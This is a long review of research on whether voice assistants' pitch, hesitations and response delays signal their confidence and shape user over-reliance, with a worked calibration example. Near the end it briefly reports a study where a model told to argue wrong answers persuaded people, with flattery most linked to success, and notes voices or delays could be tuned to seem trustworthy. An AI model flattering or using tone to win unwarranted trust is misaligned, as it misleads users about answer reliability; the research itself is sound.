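Companies have mostly described their newer voices as more natural. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice in June 2025, it promised "subtler intonation" and a "realistic cadence" with pauses and emphasis (AllSides, 2025). Some users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sudden Change in Ember's Voice in French*. One said that every other word was "um" or "uh". Another, who had chosen the voice for being direct, wrote that it now sounded as if it was making things up on the spot. Others objected that its pitch fell at the end of every sentence, which they heard as boredom.

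When OpenAI released GPT‑Live in July 2026, it again promised something closer to a real conversation. The programmer Simon Willison, who had used it for a few weeks before its release, found it very impressive. The previous voice mode still relied on a model from the GPT-4o era, so voice users had been getting answers from a much older system than people who typed (Willison, 2026). GPT‑Live gets help from GPT‑5.5, which should make more of its answers right, but that doesn't mean the voice has become better at signalling when they are wrong.

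TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice* reports more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes. The Maple voice produced 20 "hmmms" in five minutes, and its pitch often rose at the end of a sentence. The pitch of Vale, a British voice, also seemed to rise constantly, particularly on questions. Another voice, Arbor, sounded calmer but paused in odd places.

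Many of these noises were drawn-out versions of "yeah" and "sure", which show enthusiasm more than doubt, and rising pitch is normal in English questions. One person's count also can't show what most users hear. But if Maple says "hmmm" far more often than Arbor in similar conversations, much of its hesitation is probably part of the character and has little to do with the answer. The reviewer was chatting about her week, so she couldn't check whether the fillers came before the weaker answers.

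### Testing tone against confidence

None of these studies compares a model's pitch, speed or pauses with its confidence in the same answer. The measurement would not be difficult. It could follow the design that Goupil and Aucouturier used with people, with repeated questions in place of self-ratings:

1. Put several hundred factual questions of varying difficulty to a voice mode, and ask for answers in a fixed form such as "It's in Vienna", without hedges.
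2. Ask each question 20 times in separate conversations to estimate the internal confidence in each answer.
3. For each reply, measure the delay, the fillers, the speed and the loudness, and how many semitones the last accented word rises or falls from its peak or trough to the end.
4. Average these measurements over the replies that gave the same answer.
5. Test whether they vary with confidence and with accuracy, holding the other constant.

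Fixing the wording matters because a hedge has its own intonation. Even with fixed wording, hard questions tend to have unusual answers. "Ouagadougou" takes longer to say than "Paris", and a voice may stumble over it for reasons unrelated to doubt. The researchers could check for this by sending the transcripts to an ordinary synthesiser, which receives only the text. If its tone varied just as much with the first model's confidence, the words would explain the pattern. Any remaining link in the voice mode would have to come from elsewhere in the model.

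Smaller effects take more questions to detect. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly what Goupil and Aucouturier found for people's final pitch, would require about 1,600 confident answers and 1,600 doubtful ones, all to different questions. A difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 answers in each group.

Acoustic measurements would be safer than an AI judge at this stage because audio models readily follow the text. Human listeners could then rate a sample of the recordings to show whether they notice any differences.

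Researchers would need to treat delays separately, because a voice mode takes longer when it looks something up and may fill the time with a "hmmm", even though the search makes the answer more reliable. They should therefore record which questions the voice model answered itself and which it passed to another model. If its tone matched confidence only on the questions it answered itself, engineers would know that doubt was being lost in the handover between the models.

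## Whether listeners rely too much on a voice

When a user asks about a dentist's appointment and an assistant says "It's on Tuesday" in a firm voice, the user may rate the answer as accurate, believe it, or turn up on Tuesday without checking. Many researchers collect only ratings, which take seconds to give and have no consequences for the user if they are wrong.

Some experiments compare speech with text, some compare different kinds of voice, and some vary how long people wait for an answer. Few vary how confident the voice sounds, so most of the evidence on tone and reliance is indirect.

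### Speech compared with text

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone saw the answers on the screen, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. After each answer, people rated how accurate it was and how risky a mistake would be, and said whether they would check it against other sources.

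In Cohn and colleagues' study, people who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate than people who didn't. The difference was larger than average for health and smaller for medication and careers. The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they intended to check. Both groups received the same information, so the higher accuracy ratings must come from the voice. These ratings don't show over-trust, because the study compared them with the other group's ratings and not with the real accuracy of the answers.

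Decisions can change even when trust ratings don't. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 218 people to decide whether to salt the roads, using a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and not salting cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of frost was above one in three. At 40%, for example, not salting would cost $1,200 on average. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

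In one experiment, some people saw a temperature forecast as a chart. Others saw the chart without its temperature axis, so they had to rely on a written paragraph or a recording of the same words. Those who got the recording made riskier decisions but did not rate the forecast as more trustworthy. An earlier experiment by the same group had found higher trust in speech, but it used only one voice and presented speech on its own.

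Riskier decisions don't necessarily show over-trust either. The forecast included its uncertainty, so someone could believe all of it and still take too big a risk. The recording began with the most likely temperature and gave the range afterwards. A listener who remembered only the first number, which was just above freezing, might leave the roads untreated even though the chance of frost was more than one in three. People could replay the recording, but that takes more effort than glancing back at a paragraph.

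The voice also paused and slowed down to signal uncertainty, much as in the group's earlier forecasts. If listeners noticed these cues, the cues did not make them cautious enough to cancel out the effect of speech.

A third experiment, reported in Zhang's *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System* (2023), found that neither speech nor a wider pitch range had a significant effect on trust. In it, 151 people used a chatbot to find a house that met a set of requirements, some by typing and reading and others through a voice interface. Zhang suggests that an expressive voice may first attract users and later unsettle them. A simpler explanation is that six groups of about 25 people are too small to reveal a modest effect.

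The three results conflict less than they seem. All three experiments included a general rating of trust, and none found that speech raised it. Cohn and colleagues found their effect in ratings of individual answers, and Stokes and colleagues found theirs in decisions. A company that asked its users only whether they trusted its voice assistant could miss both effects.

### Believing answers that are wrong

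In *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) gave 34 people 100 questions to read aloud, such as which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. A synthetic voice answered each one. Participants knew that half the answers were wrong, and had seven seconds after each answer to decide whether they believed it.

Participants believed 68.2% of the 100 answers, although only 50 were right. They believed 74.5% of the right answers and 61.8% of the wrong ones, or about 37 and 31 out of 50. They judged 56.4% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

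People believed 68% of the answers from a source they knew to be right 50% of the time, which looks like over-trust but may have other causes. They had nothing to lose by believing, Lavnikevich had written wrong answers that sounded plausible, and some people may say yes when they have no idea and little time to answer. As in the experiments on contours, the share of yes answers also doesn't measure how strongly people believed.

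The experiment doesn't show that the voice caused the excess belief. Lavnikevich had already given the same questions and answers to 36 other people in writing, and they believed 64.7% of the answers, so most of the excess belief evidently arises without any voice. The difference of 3.5 percentage points between the two groups could easily be chance given their size, and they also had different time limits.

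Lavnikevich used one voice for all the answers and chose it partly because it sounded confident. One participant wrote that "a confident AI voice" had led them to accept answers they couldn't judge for themselves. But 73.5% of participants said the voice had influenced them only slightly or not at all, and nearly all said they had relied on what they already knew. These self-reports are weak evidence either way. French listeners in Goupil and colleagues' experiment were mostly wrong about which features of a voice made it sound certain to them. To find out whether the voice's confidence mattered, Lavnikevich would have needed to present some answers in a doubtful voice.

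### More lifelike and more attractive voices

Some researchers expect the problem to grow as synthetic voices improve. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems, argues that people overestimate what a system can do when its voice sounds natural. She attributes this to habits from human conversation, which people apply to anything that sounds human, even when they know it is a machine. She and her colleagues drew this conclusion from earlier research and real products. The risk is plausible, but they give no figure for how many more wrong answers people would accept from a lifelike voice.

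In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of 50 British residents to rate human and AI voices reading single sentences. One group heard AI voices with no human original, and the other heard clones of the human speakers. Both kinds of AI voice sounded more dominant than the human voices, and some also sounded more trustworthy. Listeners gave these ratings before learning that any of the voices were artificial.

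The Mandarin clones that Chen and colleagues tested scored lower on trustworthiness than their human originals, so people don't trust all AI voices equally. Their trust depends on the software, the language and the choice of recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and noises from the clips and left out human recordings with hesitations, so an assistant that often says "um" might make a different impression.

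An attractive voice can also raise trust without any change in the information. *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) reports that positive and neutral tones made voice assistants sound more attractive, which in turn increased people's trust in them. The researchers recommend giving assistants more varied tones, but warn against using them to mislead. Trust gained this way has no connection with accuracy, since an assistant can sound just as pleasant when its answer is wrong. These findings, too, are based on ratings and not on measures of reliance.

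### The confidence people assume

People may expect a machine to be confident before they hear it speak. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this in seven experiments without speech. In the first, 113 people watched another person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the chooser had been, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the same rules to generate both sets of choices, so the person and the robot were equally fast and accurate.

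Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap grew to 12 points when both gave more machine-like responses, which were faster and more regular. The gap was about 9 points when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine "a computer algorithm". It shrank to 4 points when the task was to decide which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, a question closer to what people ask an assistant.

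In another experiment, participants made their own choice about the images before receiving advice from a person or an algorithm. When the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their minds 29.5% of the time. The odds of changing were about four times as high after advice from the algorithm as after advice from the person, although the two were equally accurate. The adviser gave only an answer, with no hedge, tone or stated confidence. A preference for the algorithm therefore affected people's decisions as well as their ratings of it.

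This is probably because people believe machines are good at such tasks. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, participants attributed about the same confidence to people and machines overall. To test the explanation directly, Colombatto and Fleming then showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and afterwards made both equally accurate. People still rated the algorithm with the better record nearly 4 points more confident.

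Chen and colleagues found that cloned voices sounded *less* confident than the people they copied. This seems to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's results, but Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the sound, apparently without telling listeners which voices were artificial, while Colombatto and Fleming measured the effect of the label. A real assistant has both an artificial voice and a label, so its users may assume it is confident because it is a computer, and then hear a voice that sounds slightly less sure than a person's would. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

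The assumption may also weaken with experience. In the first experiment, the gap was largest at the start of the relevant blocks and shrank as people watched more choices. An assistant's tone might therefore matter more after a few weeks of use, once users have begun to judge the assistant by its behaviour, than on the first day.

### Fast answers and slow ones

Colombatto and Fleming's participants also thought that agents who answered faster were more confident, and speed affected their judgements of the robot more than their judgements of the person. A developer might conclude that slower answers would make people more careful.

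NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov with 240 people, who used a text chatbot to draft text, brainstorm or get advice. The chatbot replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many of the people who waited thought the system was "thinking". The delay did not significantly change how often participants wrote to the chatbot or copied its text.

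A fast answer can seem both confident and careless, so the two results are compatible. They also concern different delays and tasks. Colombatto and Fleming's agents mostly chose between two images within a few seconds, a choice that takes little thought once the pattern is visible. A person who asks for help with a difficult decision may want the system to spend longer on it. If they only asked when their dentist's appointment was, a 20-second wait would more likely suggest a bad connection.

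Delay may affect belief less than it affects either kind of rating. In Lavnikevich's voice experiment, the answer came after 0.4 or 6 seconds. The table shows how often people believed it.

| Question | After 0.4 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Complex | 71.7% | 68.7% |

Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. In the text version, people believed answers to complex questions slightly more often after the long delay, but this difference was not significant either. With 34 and 36 participants, the experiments could have missed an effect of a few points.

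Delay might matter more when people can't judge an answer by its content. Lavnikevich also looked at answers that a moderate share of participants had believed. For simple questions in this group, participants believed spoken answers 71.9% of the time after the short delay and 64.5% after the long one. For complex questions there was no difference. Lavnikevich treats these comparisons as exploratory, and dividing the data in enough ways will produce some gaps of this size by chance.

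A delay is a poor warning that an assistant is guessing, because slow connections also cause delays. Tan and Nov's results also suggest that if an assistant paused before its guesses, listeners could mistakenly think it had considered them more carefully than the facts it states.

### Hedges in written answers

The best evidence that signs of doubt can reduce over-reliance comes from a study of text. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. People could consult any other source before answering.

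One group saw AI answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which questions got a hedge, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

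The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. The group that saw no AI answers could agree only by chance or through their own research.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI answers, none of them hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
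| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The first two rows show the size of the problem. Seeing the AI's answers raised agreement with them by about 11 points when they were right and 32 points when they were wrong. People who saw unhedged AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right overall, while those who did their own research got 74.2% right. However, the AI was right only 50% of the time, and a more accurate system would have done less harm.

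A first-person hedge cut agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and agreement with right answers by 3. The impersonal hedge had a larger effect within its own group, but it also led people to reject more right answers. The first-person group got more answers correct overall (72.8%), partly because its members were warier of wrong answers that had no hedge. Seeing hedges on some answers may have led them to examine the others more closely. They also said they were less willing to use the system in future. These comparisons rest on only four wrong answers and were not part of the planned analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain.

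Even when the system hedged, people accepted about half of its wrong answers. If an explicit "I'm not sure" leaves that much over-reliance, a slight rise in pitch at the end of a sentence is unlikely to remove it. A written hedge stays on the screen and is hard to misread. Most people in the two hedging groups took it to mean that the system had trouble with that particular question. A rise in pitch is easier to misread, because it can also be a way to check that the user is listening or just how the voice usually sounds.

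*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a way to test hedges that match or contradict the truth. People saw trivia questions and the beginning of a reply from an assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", then decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, and the researchers set the points so that always relying or always looking up would total zero. To score well, people had to tell right answers from wrong ones, using only the hedges as clues.

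In one version, Marvin sounded certain when right and doubtful when wrong. In another, Marvin sounded certain of wrong answers, such as Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu, and in a third, doubtful about right ones, such as Port Vila. This separates the harm of tempting people to accept errors from the harm of making them waste time checking right answers. Kim and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid first-person expressions of confidence, which may increase over-reliance.

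A system's certainty can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, and people can feel surer of a decision without following the AI's advice. But users who feel surer because an assistant seemed certain may be less likely to check the answer later.

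### Learning from mistakes

A user might start out trusting an assistant too much and learn to be careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with text conversations. People answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right in one group and always wrong in another.

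When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust the model. The model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. This difference was not reliable, which means people couldn't tell which kind of assistant they had. The questions were hard enough that students who answered them without help got only 47% right, so participants had little chance of noticing the errors by themselves.

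Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In a further experiment with feedback, people followed language models more often than human advisers, 83% of the time compared with 65%. This result and Colombatto and Fleming's advice experiment both suggest that users start with a generous opinion of a machine's answers.

Investment games also suggest that results can matter more than the voice. Cohn and colleagues cite one in which people put more money into a system with a standard southern British accent than into systems with Liverpool or Birmingham accents, but only when the system gave good returns. Stokes and colleagues cite another in which changing the voice made no significant difference, and people responded to their partner's behaviour.

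Users of a voice assistant get feedback on some answers but not others. Someone who is told the wrong day for a dentist appointment will find out and remember the mistake, but someone who is told the wrong planet has the shortest day will probably never know. A confident tone is most likely to mislead people when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer and have no chance to learn from the mistake.

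### Voices designed to win trust

Companies already advertise voices by their effect on listeners. Lavnikevich's voice came from a catalogue that calls it "Warm, Trustworthy, and Relatable". Microsoft describes Eric, one of the voices in the road-salting experiment, as having a "soft-spoken confidence, inspiring trust and reliability". These descriptions apply whatever the voice reads out. A developer who picks Eric for a weather forecast may only want something pleasant, but the voice would make an invented forecast sound just as reliable as a real one.

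A voice is manipulative when someone uses it to get people to accept claims they would otherwise question. Lavan and colleagues warn that realistic voices could help people commit fraud or spread false information. A listener who trusts a friend or relative can extend that trust to a clone of their voice. If the voice is unfamiliar, a confident tone might still discourage the listener from asking for evidence.

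Kim and colleagues point out that someone could add hedges to false statements to make them more persuasive. A few of their participants already suspected the system of hedging to seem human and thoughtful, or to avoid blame. Tan and Nov's results suggest another method, holding back a finished answer for several seconds so that it seems carefully considered. NYU's article raises the question of whether designers should use timing this way at all, and whether they should tell users if they do.

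Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not stop them from relying too much on its voice. Schmitt suggests such reminders, particularly for children and patients, but also observes that people respond to a lifelike voice as if it were a person even when they know it isn't. Van Zant and Berger found that a human speaker's persuasive tone still worked on listeners who had noticed the attempt to persuade them. A reminder corrects a false belief about who is speaking but doesn't help the user judge whether a particular answer is right.

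Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in the conversations they analysed. A warm voice could make flattery more effective or more obvious, but these conversations were in writing, so they can't show which.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on tone and over-reliance has to vary how sure the voice sounds, include both right and wrong answers, and record what people believe or do. The table shows how far the closest experiments meet these requirements.

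| Experiment | What varied in the delivery | Right and wrong answers compared | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Speech or text only | No | Rated the answers |
| Zhang | Speech or text, and pitch range | No | Rated their trust |
| Stokes and colleagues | Speech, text or chart, and six voices | No | Decided whether to salt the roads |
| Lavnikevich | Delay | Yes | Believed or disbelieved each answer |
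| Kim and colleagues | Written hedges | Yes | Gave their own final answer |

The comparison of six voices in the road-salting experiment is the closest to a test of tone. People were slightly more confident in their decisions when the voice was high for its gender, even though listeners usually hear low voices as more confident. But the experiment used only three female and three male voices, and they differed in much more than pitch. One was a bright voice meant for search results, and another was a warm voice meant for children's stories. The other differences between voices had little effect on decisions or trust.

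*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses the question more directly. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, choose a diagnosis and say how confident they are. They then hear an AI recommendation that either confirms or contradicts their choice, in a human-like or a machine-like voice, and make a final diagnosis. Each participant does this eight times, four with each voice. The researchers predicted that people would more readily accept confirmation from the human-like voice because it would seem more credible.

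This design measures a decision and lets the voice vary independently of the advice. But advice can be right or wrong whether it confirms or contradicts a diagnosis, so a preference for agreement is not the same as over-reliance. How human-like a voice is also doesn't determine how confident it sounds.

None of these experiments gives people the same AI answers, some right and some wrong, in a sure voice and an unsure one, and then counts how many of each they accept. Without that comparison, several questions remain open:

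- whether a sure tone makes people accept more wrong answers, and whether it does so more than for right ones
- whether an unsure tone makes people check, or only makes them like the assistant less
- whether a final fall or rise has any effect on reliance once speed, pauses and loudness are the same
- whether tone still matters when the words contain a hedge, as in a firm "It's probably on Tuesday"
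- whether any effect lasts after users have had weeks to get used to the voice

The effect of the voice could also depend on what the user already knows. Someone who remembers booking the dentist for Thursday will probably reject "It's on Tuesday" in any tone. A test using only questions that users can already answer would show no effect of the voice, while one using obscure questions might show a large effect that seldom arises in ordinary use.

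## Matching the voice to the model's confidence: a worked analysis

To make a voice match a model's certainty, an engineer would need an estimate of how likely each claim is to be right, a rule for turning that estimate into a tone, and a table of what listeners infer from each tone. The table has to come from listening tests, because designers can't rely on their own ears and eyes. In *Expressing Uncertainty with a Talking Head in a Multimodal Question-Answering System* (2007), Marsi and van Rooden animated a face to look doubtful, following published descriptions of how people show doubt. The head movements worked roughly as intended, but the 50 Dutch viewers rated the doubtful eyebrow movements as slightly certain, at 3.26 on a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain).

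No such table exists yet for pitch contours, so all the probabilities and cue sizes in the example below are made up. The example can still show how the parts fit together and how good each one has to be.

### Adding up the cues

Suppose a listener hears "I think it's Tuesday" in a neutral tone and takes it to mean a 70% chance. A fall should raise that figure and a fall-rise should lower it. Adding percentage points doesn't work, because a cue worth 20 points would turn 90% into 110%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

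log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, higher chances are positive and lower ones negative, with no limit in either direction. Each cue can therefore add or subtract a fixed amount:

log-odds heard = log-odds from the words + shift from the tone

1. The words give odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and log-odds of 0.85.
2. A fall adds 0.6, which makes 1.45. Converted back into a probability, that is 81%.
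3. A fall-rise subtracts 0.6, which leaves 0.25, or 56%.

A shift of 0.6 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.8. It changes the listener's estimate less when the words already express high confidence. If the listener took the words to mean 95%, a falling pitch would raise that only to 97%.

If the assistant is right 70% of the time when it says "I think", the neutral voice gives listeners the correct impression. The fall makes them 11 points too confident, and the fall-rise makes them 14 points too doubtful. Tone can help only if some of the answers worded "I think" are more reliable than others.

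### When some answers are better than others

Now suppose that half of these answers are right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average is still 70% and the words are the same, so tone is the listener's only way to tell which kind of answer this is.

To compare voices, one can score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, subtract the listener's belief, square the difference and average the results. This is the mean squared error, and lower is better. For answers with accuracy p and a listener who believes them with probability b, it comes to:

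p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

The first term on the right-hand side is the error due to chance. A listener who knows that an answer has a 50% chance of being right still can't know whether it is right. This term is 0.09 for the better answers and 0.25 for the worse ones, an average of 0.17, and no voice can bring the average error below that. The second term is the error added by believing the wrong percentage.

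If the pitch falls on every answer, the listener gives each one an 81% chance of being correct. The penalty is (0.90 − 0.81)², or 0.008, on the better answers and (0.50 − 0.81)², or 0.096, on the worse ones. The average penalty is 0.052, and adding 0.17 gives 0.222. The table shows the result for other voices, again with illustrative numbers.

| Voice | Belief in the 90% answers | Belief in the 50% answers | Mean squared error |
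|---|---|---|---|
| Always a fall | 81% | 81% | 0.222 |
| Always neutral | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Fall on the 90% answers, fall-rise on the 50% answers | 81% | 56% | 0.176 |
| Fall or fall-rise at random | 81% or 56% | 81% or 56% | 0.226 |

Matching the pitch contour to the model's accuracy removes nearly all the avoidable error. Choosing the contour at random does slightly worse than always using a falling contour, and clearly worse than a neutral voice, because the listener reacts to pitch differences that are unrelated to accuracy.

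Most real signals would be somewhere in between. If the contour suited the answer 60% of the time, the error would be 0.216, still higher than with a neutral voice. Answers with a fall would be right 74% of the time and those with a fall-rise 66% of the time, so the tone would carry some information. But listeners would judge those chances to be 81% and 56%, overestimating the difference. The contour has to suit the answer about 54% of the time to beat a constant fall and about 66% of the time to beat a neutral voice.

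These thresholds assume that listeners' habits don't change. Someone who used the assistant for months and often found out whether it had been right might learn the true figures of 74% and 66%, and would then do slightly better than with a neutral voice (0.208). A new user wouldn't have this advantage. A neutral voice may also be hard to build, because Jiang's listeners thought neutral recordings sounded fairly sure.

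### A rule for choosing the tone

The squared error is smallest when the listener's belief is closest to the accuracy, so the assistant should use the tone whose percentage in the table is nearest to the model's confidence. Listeners hear the three tones as 81%, 70% and 56% sure, and the boundaries are halfway between those values. The assistant would use a fall above about 75%, a neutral tone from 63% to 75%, and a fall-rise below 63%. An answer at 30% confidence would still sound 56% sure with a fall-rise, so the assistant would also need to change the wording.

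The rule works only if the confidence estimate is calibrated, and language models' estimates often aren't. Training can improve them. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a text model to state a confidence score, p, after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 by stating 60%, but only 0.27 by stating 90%.

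This training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the mean squared error from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Assigning 36% confidence to every answer would have given a mean squared error of about 0.23, so the trained scores help separate right answers from wrong ones.

For speech, though, a score that follows the answer may come too late. A cascade can wait for the score before synthesising anything, but a model that speaks while it generates has already set the tone. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker before it reached an answer whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. The marker therefore earns a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below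 57%, a threshold that works much like the boundary for a fall-rise. After training, 59% of wrong answers contained the marker, up from 38%, so a voice that relied on it would still sound firm on about two wrong answers in five.

### A robot that hesitated by rule

A robot in a Microsoft building has already used a rule of this kind, although its doubt was about people's behaviour and not about facts. Bohus and Horvitz (2014), in *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, wanted the robot, which gave visitors directions, to stop talking at people who were walking away. Before each turn, it compared the estimated probability that the visitor was leaving with three thresholds:

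1. If the probability was low, the robot carried on with its next sentence.
2. If it was somewhat higher, the robot said "So…" or "Let's see…".
3. If it was higher still, the robot paused silently.
4. If it was very high, the robot ended the conversation.

The hesitations gave the robot time to see what the person did next. Across 509 conversations, the robot chose at random whether to hesitate and whether to estimate the probability with a hand-written formula or with a forecast learned from earlier visitors. The table shows how often an annotator judged that the robot had awkwardly carried on while people were leaving.

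| Source of the probability | Without hesitations | With hesitations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | 47.4% | 40.7% |
| Learned forecast | 41.6% | 22.7% |

Hesitating helped much more when the forecast was better. The drop of 7 points with the hand-written formula could be due to chance in groups of about 130 conversations, but the drop of 19 points with the learned forecast is too large for that. The annotator found 86% of the hesitations acceptable with the forecast and 63% without it. As in the worked example, the value of a varied delivery depends on the signal that controls it. But one person made the judgements, and Bohus and Horvitz chose most of the thresholds by watching a few conversations.

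### How the scheme can fail

Words and tone can express the same doubt twice. Suppose the model is 50% sure and writes "It might be Tuesday", which the listener would take as 50% in a neutral tone. If the synthesiser also receives the low confidence and adds a fall-rise, the listener hears 35%. The remedy is to use tone only for what the words leave out:

shift needed = log-odds of the model's confidence − log-odds from the words

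For "It might be Tuesday" at 50% confidence, the shift needed from tone is zero, so the tone should be neutral. For "I think it's Tuesday" at 90%, it is 2.20 − 0.85, or 1.35. That is more than twice the shift a falling pitch produces, so the assistant should drop "I think". This correction assumes that the effects of words and tone add together, which wasn't always true for synthetic voices, so the engineer would have to test the two together.

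A rise may also sound like a question or an unfinished turn. Hesitations carry a similar risk. Bohus and Horvitz found that their robot's "So…" sometimes made people who were leaving turn round and stop, and they suggest that "um" or "uh" might work better because it doesn't invite a reply in the same way. An assistant could hesitate before the uncertain word and then end with a falling pitch, as in "It's on, uh, Tuesday." This should keep the sentence from sounding like a question, though the fall may also make the assistant sound less doubtful.

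In the experiments on implied meaning, listeners also took the fall-rise more readily as a hint that a stronger statement was false than as a sign that the speaker didn't know. The illustrative −0.6 could therefore be close to zero for a plain fact such as a date, in which case the calculation would favour words or a hesitation over the fall-rise.

Listeners also differ in how they respond to a fall-rise. Suppose it shifts half of them by −1.2 and leaves the other half unmoved. The average shift is still −0.6, but after "I think it's Tuesday" one half gives the answer a 41% chance of being right and the other half gives it 70%. If such answers are right half the time, the avoidable error is 0.024 instead of 0.004, and a table of average shifts would not show the difference. Speakers of dialects with many rising statements, such as Australian English, could easily form a group that responds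 differently, as could people who hear the same rise differently in a female voice.

An engineer could compile a separate table of measurements for each language and dialect, and let users try a few examples when they choose a voice. The size of the contour should also suit the voice. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) calculates the normal range of pitch variation from more than 4,000 hours of English conversation. A range covering the middle 90% of recordings should flag about 10% of human speech as unusual. It flagged 21% of the calmest speech, and this dropped to 10% when calm speech was compared only with other calm speech. A fall-rise of 4 semitones may therefore stand out in a calm voice and go unnoticed in a lively one.

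The topic can matter too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if both are equally common. If tone works the same way, one table won't suit both medical questions and appointments.

Long answers are harder still, because the model's confidence can vary within them. In "It's on Tuesday, at ten, with Dr Lee", the model may be 95% sure of the day and 60% sure of the time. A fall-rise on "ten" wouldn't help, because English speakers routinely use one there to show that more is coming. The final contour is on "Lee", which may not be in doubt. A single tone for the whole answer doesn't work well either. If each of three independent claims has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%, but a user who needs just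 the day needs a tone that reflects 80%. The assistant could give each claim its own sentence and put the doubtful one last: "It's on Tuesday, with Dr Lee. I think it's at ten." That takes longer to say, and it conveys the doubt mostly through wording rather than pitch.

Training may also remove the doubtful tones. Ulmer and colleagues describe research on reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training by predicting how much people will like them. These models gave plain statements high scores and hedged ones negative scores. The research covered text, but training a voice on listeners' preferences could well have the same result, since listeners often prefer fluent, lively speech.

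A developer could add a reward for calibration. The formula that Guo and colleagues applied to the model's stated confidence would also work with the listener's belief, b. The reward would be 2b − b² for a right answer and −b² for a wrong one. In the worked example, replacing a fall with a fall-rise on a 50% answer raises this reward by 0.09 on average. If the fall earns over 0.09 more than the fall-rise for pleasantness, training will still favour the fall.

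Ulmer and colleagues describe a similar method for text, LACIE, which trains one model on whether another model, playing the listener, accepts its right and wrong answers. A voice version would need a simulated listener that responds to tone as people do, but audio models so far tend to follow the words instead.

Companies may have a commercial reason to try matching the voice to the model's confidence. The same review cites research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged lasted better.

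### Whether a machine's hesitation is feigned

People usually hesitate because they are searching for a word or an answer. An assistant may have the word "Tuesday" ready and play an "um" before it anyway. One can object that this is a pretence, because it suggests a search that isn't happening and may lead the user to think of the assistant as a person.

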